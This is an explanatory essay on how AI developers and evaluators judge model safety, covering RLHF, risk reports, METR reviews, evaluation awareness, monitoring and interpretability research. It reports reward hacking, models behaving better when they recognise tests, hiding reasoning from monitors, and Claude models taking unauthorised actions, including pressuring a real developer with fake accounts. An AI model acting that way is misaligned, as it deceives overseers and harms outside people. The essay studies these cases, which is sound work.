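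The description is accurate about the weights, which no person chooses, but it understates how much else people choose, including the data, the design and the rewards, as Brooks pointed out in reply to Sutton. The comparison with a plant is also limited, because a developer can copy a network exactly, record every value inside it and change any weight to see what happens.

If LeCun's comparison with aspirin holds, growing a system does not rule out using it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a drug does not become more capable each year, and that a much more capable AI will face choices unlike any its developers could test. The dispute over emergent abilities gives their answer some support, since developers have repeatedly failed to foresee what a larger model could do. David Cox had raised a similar difficulty in 2001 about using black boxes to predict what happens in new conditions.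 But aims that nobody designed are not necessarily dangerous, so the case for a halt needs further argument about what training tends to produce.

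## Judging safety by behaviour

Developers cannot read a language model's aims from its weights, so they shape and test its behaviour instead. In behavioural evaluation, researchers judge a model by what it does in tests, without examining its internals. By 2026 companies were using such tests to help decide whether a powerful model might contribute to a catastrophe.

### Training from human feedback

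A model that has only learned to continue text often fails to do what people ask. When OpenAI's staff asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a list of similar requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors supplying the judgments:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.
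2. The model produced between four and nine answers to each of many further requests, and a contractor ranked them.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that agreed with the rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher.

The reward model turns a difference in scores into a prediction about the contractor:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

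If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the contractor prefers A is 73%. If the contractor preferred B, gradient descent raises B's score and lowers A's.

In the last step, a model that chased the score alone might drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

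score − *β* × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the model originally gave A 10% of the time. Each answer's best new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score ÷ *β*). The probability of A rises to 23% with *β* = 1 and to 94% with *β* = 0.2.

The calculation uses only people's preferences and the probabilities of texts. Nobody has to know how the network produces an answer, before or after training.

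Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3.

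The method also has a weakness, which is that it rewards whatever looks good to the judge. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind saw this in 2017, when they used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers could see what had gone wrong and fix it, but a judge who cannot check an answer may reward a false one. When users explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did, so its improvement was not a general reduction in harm.

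### How a company clears a model for release

Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and list the safeguards a model needs once it passes each threshold. Before releasing a model, the developer tests whether it has reached a threshold. The developer also runs an alignment assessment, which checks whether the model behaves as intended, largely by putting it in simulated situations where it could deceive or sabotage. It then publishes the results in a system card.

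These frameworks are promises that a company makes to itself and can change. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the company's 2026 framework had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argues more broadly that a company can raise the industry's standards much more effectively from the frontier. On that view, Anthropic would give up the position from which it hopes to do good if it held a model back until someone understood it.

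Outside testers also evaluate AI models. The nonprofit METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it concluded, partly from other evidence, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

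In its review of Mythos 5.1 three months later, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary. Nearly all of the evidence was about what the model did.

Evidence from inside the model now appears alongside behavioural test results. For the September 2025 system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found patterns of internal activity linked to recognising a test. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which they could not have learned by reading its answers. In its review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed interpretability among Anthropic's evidence, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside testing. Interpretability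 therefore helps researchers check behavioural results, but Anthropic does not require an explanation of how a model works before releasing it.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

In 2025, Anthropic began publishing arguments about the danger from its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its risk rating from very low in February to low.

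Anthropic's risk report defines misalignment as a fact about a model's internal workings, which is unusual for a document that has to infer misalignment mainly from behaviour. In the definition, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, misalignment is "a latent property of a specific computation". A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. Understanding it that well might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist", and the computation need not show in anything the model does.

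The inference has several steps. Anthropic divides the risk into parts and treats each one as a product:

risk = probability of the misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It argues that known misbehaviour does little harm compared with a catastrophe. Severe misalignment across a wide range of situations would probably have shown up in training, in tests or in earlier models of the same family. Misalignment that appears only in special circumstances is harder to rule out. But a model would probably have to act on it many times to cause a catastrophe, and the company's monitors would probably catch at least one attempt.

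All this depends on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the oversight that Anthropic relies on. In tests, the models are poor at reasoning without writing the steps down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising what they do. Anthropic accepts, as Mowshowitz notes, that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts the evidence, because a model with strong covert capabilities could hide them in a test. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

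The monitors are language models that read much of the work Claude does inside Anthropic. A further stage filters out false alarms, and people review about 50 cases a week. In Anthropic's trials, the filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms. That may be acceptable if a dangerous model would make many attempts and the filter misses them at random. It is much less reassuring if the attempts are so similar that the filter could discard them all.

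### Why METR agreed and was not satisfied

METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR says the company's feedback did not change its conclusions.

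METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because it trusted the safeguards or alignment training. It described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

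The reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters as much as the agreement. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to argue that an AI system is safe, including that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, and that it can be trusted not to try. A bank has good reason to feel safe with a clerk who does not know the vault's combination, even if the clerk is dishonest and the alarms are bad, but that reason no longer holds once the clerk learns the combination. METR (2025) had given a similar reason a year earlier, when it reviewed the pilot report and agreed that the risk was low partly because the models were not capable enough.

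Meanwhile it was getting harder to show that the models were limited. In February, Anthropic had claimed that there was very little risk from models automating research. Its tests had become too easy to distinguish between models, so it had relied on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. By August, Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports.

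Anthropic built a new test from problems its own researchers had solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, and the company thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk in July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which automation doubles the pace of AI progress.

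In Anthropic's defence, it published an argument that others could attack, raised its own rating after some embarrassing incidents, and stated many of the weaknesses that METR and Mowshowitz later criticised. It still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but chose "low" because it was less certain of them.

Anthropic responded to doubts about its evidence mainly by letting METR see more. On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, it announced that six METR staff were getting roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. They also got company hardware and desks, and Anthropic gave up any veto over their published risk analysis, as the Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported.

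The first results of closer access were mixed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up its competitors. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders must therefore trust METR's interpretation of the evidence as well as Anthropic's tests.

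### What a clean record can establish

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of situations. The probability that it passes *n* independent tests without a single failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that misbehaves with probability *p* = 0.0003 on each test has about a 5% chance of passing all *n* = 10,000 tests. So 10,000 clean tests rule out only rates above roughly 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If people give the model ten million tasks a day, it could misbehave 3,000 times a day. Like the mathematical case for held-out test sets, this calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use.

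Models can often tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best model separated them with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and people reached 0.92. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.1% of them.

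How much a clean record proves depends on how often a dangerous model would also have produced one. Suppose people put the chance of dangerous misalignment at 10% before testing, and a safe model always passes. If a dangerous model would pass 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it would pass 80% of the time because it recognises the tests, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. METR (2026) raised doubts about this pass rate in a March 2026 review of an earlier report. Its main disagreement with Anthropic concerned the risk that models' awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment assessment.

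Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in July, well after the events, by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts that the search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely, and found nothing else as serious. Mowshowitz asked why anyone should be sure the company would notice a dangerous model if it had not noticed these break-ins at the time.

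Something similar happened when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The safeguards that come with released models were off in all these tests, so the results don't show what customers would encounter.

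Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Behavioural testing deserves some credit for having found both faults, which earlier system cards described, but it did not show when they would lead to a break-in.

Newer models did better when Anthropic and the institute examined them, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised that they were being tested. Both explanations predict the same good behaviour in the test. More realistic tests would help, since a model that cannot recognise a test cannot adjust to it. Otherwise, someone has to find out what is going on inside the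 model.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web reports that classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons were not running on the conversations of Anthropic's contractors for eleven months from May 2025. About 133 million conversations were affected. Finding this failure did not require interpretability, only a check that the classifiers were running.

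### Safety scores that track capability

Safety researchers have their own benchmarks for qualities such as truthfulness and moral judgment. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether progress on these benchmarks was progress in safety. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and computed the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This single number accounted for about three quarters of the variation in scores. They then measured how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with this number.

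Scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with general capability. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly, the correlation with capability was about 0.8. A developer could therefore raise the score just by building a more capable model and present the result as a safety achievement. The researchers called this safetywashing. On other benchmarks, more capable models were little better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers, and they contained more knowledge that would be useful for making weapons.

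The choice of formula can determine whether one model's confidence looks more reliable than another's. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60%, while another is right 90% of the time and always gives 90%. The Brier score, the same squared-difference measure as in the pneumonia example, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, and lower is better. The second model scores much better, although the stated confidence of both matches their success rates exactly. A measure that only compares stated confidence with the actual success rate gives both models a perfect score.

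A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If a more capable model gives fewer false answers about medicine, its users are safer, whatever the cause. Newer models have usually had both more safety training and more computation, so a correlation across models cannot separate their effects. Ren and colleagues have the better argument about where to spend effort, since companies will pay for greater capability anyway. Their finding also matters for release decisions, because a safety score that rises mainly with capability provides little evidence about whether a capable model would misuse its abilities.

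Researchers have since tried to study misuse of that kind more directly, using scenarios in which a model might scheme or blackmail someone. But Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies that describe misalignment in human terms need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions, a warning that applies to alarming results as well as reassuring ones.

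### Three state laws

American states have started to turn the companies' voluntary practice into law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and most of its duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and of any role outside evaluators had in it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger.

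New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law relies on disclosure instead. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

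None of these duties requires a developer to explain how a model works before releasing it. California's law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so a company whose framework includes only behavioural tests has to run only those tests. A law that required a detailed explanation would amount to a ban on frontier models, because nobody can yet provide one. But legislators could have asked developers to report what they had tried to find out about a model's internals and what remained unexplained, much as Rudin wanted organisations to report how well readable models perform.

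### How other industries certify their products

Supporters of behavioural testing can point out that nobody expects a regulator to understand every part of an aeroplane. Before the Boeing 777 entered service, Boeing bent the wings of a test aircraft until they broke, at 154% of the greatest load it expected in flight. American rules require 150%, and let manufacturers substitute calculations for tests only where experience has shown the method to be reliable. Regulators therefore trust tests more than theory, as LeCun recommended when he compared networks with drugs.

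But Boeing knew which test to run, because engineers understand how loads act on a wing. They can choose the worst case and be fairly sure that milder ones are safe. Anthropic's testers have no similar way to find the worst situation for a language model. They also have less time than people running drug trials, which usually take years. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only three months earlier.

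Testing alone is not enough for the software that flies an aeroplane. Regulators want catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years, and Butler and Finelli of NASA explained in 1993 that no feasible testing programme could establish such a rate. Makers of flight software must therefore also show how they built it, by tracing each requirement to the code that carries it out and testing that code thoroughly. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "do not deceive the user" to particular ones of a neural network's weights in the same way.

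From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full pollution controls during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring the exhaust of cars in ordinary traffic. Better behavioural tests were enough to catch the fraud without reading the software, but by then the cars had been on sale for five years.

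Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written the deception into the cars' software. Contag and colleagues (2017) found the code and wrote a program that searched about 900 versions of the software for similar tricks. If a language model learned during training to behave differently in tests, no engineer would have written that rule, so there would be no line of code to search for.

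## How interpretability teams changed their aims

Mechanistic interpretability is an organised attempt to find the instructions behind a particular behaviour in a neural network, as Contag and colleagues did in Volkswagen's software. In 2022 Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, compared the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, and a patient person can work out from these what the program does. Olah hoped to do the same with a network's weights. Researchers in the 1990s had turned small trained networks into rules, but language models are millions of times larger. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both built teams to reverse-engineer networks, but by the end of 2026 this was no longer either team's main aim.

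### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

The obvious parts of a network to study are its units, which researchers in this field call neurons. Some neurons in image networks were easy to interpret. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), recalls one that detected cars with the help of others that detected wheels. But most neurons in language models seemed to respond to a jumble of words and ideas. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to study, citing one in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

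The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several of them. Suppose two neurons have to record three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the number in that concept's row, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A text about France alone sets the neurons to 1 and 0. The total is then 1 for France and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. The negative totals become zero, so the next layer reads all three concepts correctly. If the text is about French football, the two patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts come out at about half strength. That does little harm if the concepts rarely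 occur together. But a researcher who looks only at neuron 2 will see it go up for football and down for cooking, for no obvious reason.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. Researchers build and use one as follows:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activity of one layer for each token.
2. Train an encoder to turn each record into a much longer list of numbers, called features, none of which can be negative.
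3. Train a decoder to rebuild the original activity. It has a fixed pattern for each feature, multiplies the pattern by the feature's value and adds up the results.
4. During training, penalise large feature values as well as errors in rebuilding, so that the encoder uses only a few features for each token.
5. Read the passages in which a feature is strongest, give it a name, then test the name by changing the feature's value and checking what the model writes.

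The fourth step uses this formula:

loss = (original activity − rebuilt activity)² + penalty × sum of the features

In the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would find three features, one for each row of the table. Anthropic's 2023 study split the activity of 512 neurons in a very small model into more than 4,000 features. The company later found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so the 30 million were probably a small fraction of the total.

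The penalty also makes features come out weaker than they are. With a penalty of 0.2, the loss is lowest when the encoder gives a feature a value 0.1 below its true value. A feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 disappears. Later designs reduced this shrinkage, but the rebuilt activity still differed from the original.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated how much this matters. Replacing the activity of just one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually left a language model predicting text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Most papers reported the raw increase in loss, which made the damage look small. In the scaling-law table earlier, going from 10 billion parameters to 1 billion raises the loss only from 1.99 to 2.38. Safety researchers also have no way of knowing whether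 an autoencoder has left out the part that matters.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that used a related method to trace how features affect one another. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model worked out the state first and had not just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

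The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said that even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They had also chosen the prompts themselves, so the share might be different for the long, messy requests that people send.

Amodei's essay came out a month later. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that would show a model's faults, including any tendency to deceive. He said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of the workings of very powerful systems.

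He headed a leading developer and rejected in principle the idea of building systems nobody understood, but he expected that his industry might build them before it could understand them. He thought a reliable scan for even very advanced models would take five to ten years, while AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. To gain time, he wanted more researchers to join the field. He also wanted export controls on chips, so that democracies would have a large enough lead over China to use part of it for work on interpretability. He opposed a legal requirement to scan models because it was not yet clear what such a law should require companies to do.

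### Google DeepMind's turn to measurable tasks

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) admit that they learned little in the first six months because they were trying to reconstruct a model's internal activity more accurately with fewer features. They improved on this measure without knowing how low the error had to be for the features to be useful.

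They learned more by testing the method on practical tasks. One was detecting a known property of a text, which is usually done with a linear probe. A probe is much like the logistic regression in the pneumonia study, except that its inputs are a network's activity instead of a patient's test results. The team predicted that a probe built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text. In March 2025 it reported that this prediction was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

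Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that distinguish people and places the model knows facts about from those it doesn't. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, Nanda says the method is good for generating hypotheses, but simpler tools beat it once researchers know which concept they are looking for.

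His favourite example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour in safety tests had fallen to 0% because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activity on a prompt describing a test and on one describing a real user, then subtracted one record from the other to get a steering vector. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activity during the safety tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

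On 1 December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". The team said researchers should choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers could still explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that can test whether they have found anything.

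Nanda and colleagues also gave technical reasons. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment understates what the first part does. Models now also work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, whereas most methods explain the choice of a single token. The team did not rule out that complete reverse-engineering would eventually succeed. Nanda was more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin, where he said the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

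### Anthropic's turn to monitoring

Anthropic made a similar change over the following year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, says that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into readable components, but this had proved difficult. The team was now concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at other levels of detail.

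One main reason was that people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This weakens Anthropic's August case for low risk, which relied partly on its models being poor at unwritten reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other main reason was a series of incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems. Investigators wanted to know what situation the models thought they were in, and could not always tell from transcripts alone.

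*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a new tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The tool uses two copies of a model, trained together. The first describes a record of activity, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so.

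This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. A description might contain invented details along with enough real information to rebuild the activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods. The descriptions are post-hoc explanations in Lipton's sense, and they leave out how the model arrived at the activity. That may not matter for monitoring, just as a guard who learns of a planned burglary doesn't need to know how the idea arose.

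Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind on deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. In October, METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Four weeks before 2027, the company had useful tools but was still far from detecting most problems reliably.

### New evidence that neurons are readable

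Meanwhile, other researchers were questioning the main reason for building sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's ordinary neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as an autoencoder's features. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In their work on the early image networks, Cammarata and Olah had found the standard example of superposition, a car detector that seemed to spread its signal across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination.

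In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Two studies in 2023 had found far fewer interpretable neurons. In one, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in the other about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

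Cammarata thinks many neurons looked like random mixtures because researchers had not watched them develop. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might find no connection between its triggers.

In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a newer Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage.

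Both figures are less impressive than they sound. A loss 2.9% higher is roughly what the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts for a model with 30% fewer parameters, though the law comes from much older models. The 95% comes from comparing passages that activate the neuron with random text. A description such as "sea voyages" would pass that test easily even if the neuron responded only to the *Titanic*. A harder test switched the neuron off and had a model use the description to imitate its strong activity token by token. The imitation made up for 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

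Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons do instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron that responds both to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the Gospel of John. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. By this measure, a neuron can have one meaning even if it responds to very different texts, so part of the old disagreement over whether neurons have single meanings was about whether to count the inputs they respond to or the effects they have.

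The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. This worked better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it, a difference that a test of the model's answers could easily have missed.

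Goodfire's findings have also drawn criticism. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons 23 models must each keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to examine the largest model's neurons for a single token. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire had left out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

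This does not refute the claim that 90% of neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. Cammarata also warns that the figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single thing. The 2023 studies used different models and weaker tools, so comparing against them cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the networks rather than the tools. Goodfire also has a commercial interest. OpenAI discussed acquiring it or forming a partnership, and Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The results of Shone and Dunlap are some reassurance, since they worked at a different company and used a different measure.

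If the findings hold up, networks are more decomposable than Lipton and most others believed, because many of their parts have an intuitive meaning. They would still be nowhere near simulatable, since a person can understand each part and still be unable to follow the whole computation. Anthropic announced its new priorities ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their encouraging results on neurons, which suggests that unreadable neurons were not the only obstacle to the original programme.

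### Whether partial understanding is enough

Some critics thought the original aim was mistaken from the start. In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that large networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that nobody should expect to reduce them to simple mechanisms. A large model's weights can take up a terabyte, so an explanation the length of a thousand-page book, about three megabytes of text, would be over 300,000 times smaller than the model.

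Hendrycks and Hiscott also pointed to a decade of disappointments. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers worked out how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test, but their explanation only partly held when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted researchers to work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that go with properties such as honesty, much as meteorologists forecast storms without following every molecule.

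The size of a network is a good argument against seeking a complete account of it, but a weaker one against searching for a particular mechanism, since a programmer can fix a fault without reading the whole program. Patterns found by top-down methods also have the problem that David Cox raised about black boxes in 2001. A pattern that correlates with honesty in today's tests may stop doing so in new conditions, and researchers can't predict when without knowing why the pattern exists.

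Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, still defends the original aim. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model, and that reports that the programme is dead are exaggerated. Gao's group has trained small networks in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections and researchers can trace a simple task through a handful of parts. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that such networks will become efficient enough to replace the leading models. Theorists working on learning mechanics also leave this work to others.

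The change of aims is arguably a return to accepting ignorance. The DeepMind team wants even ambitious research to show its worth through results on tasks. Machine learning made much the same move in the 1990s, when accuracy was easier to score than comprehensibility and readable models gradually fell out of favor. A young researcher who has to beat a simple probe within months has little reason to spend years working out a mechanism.

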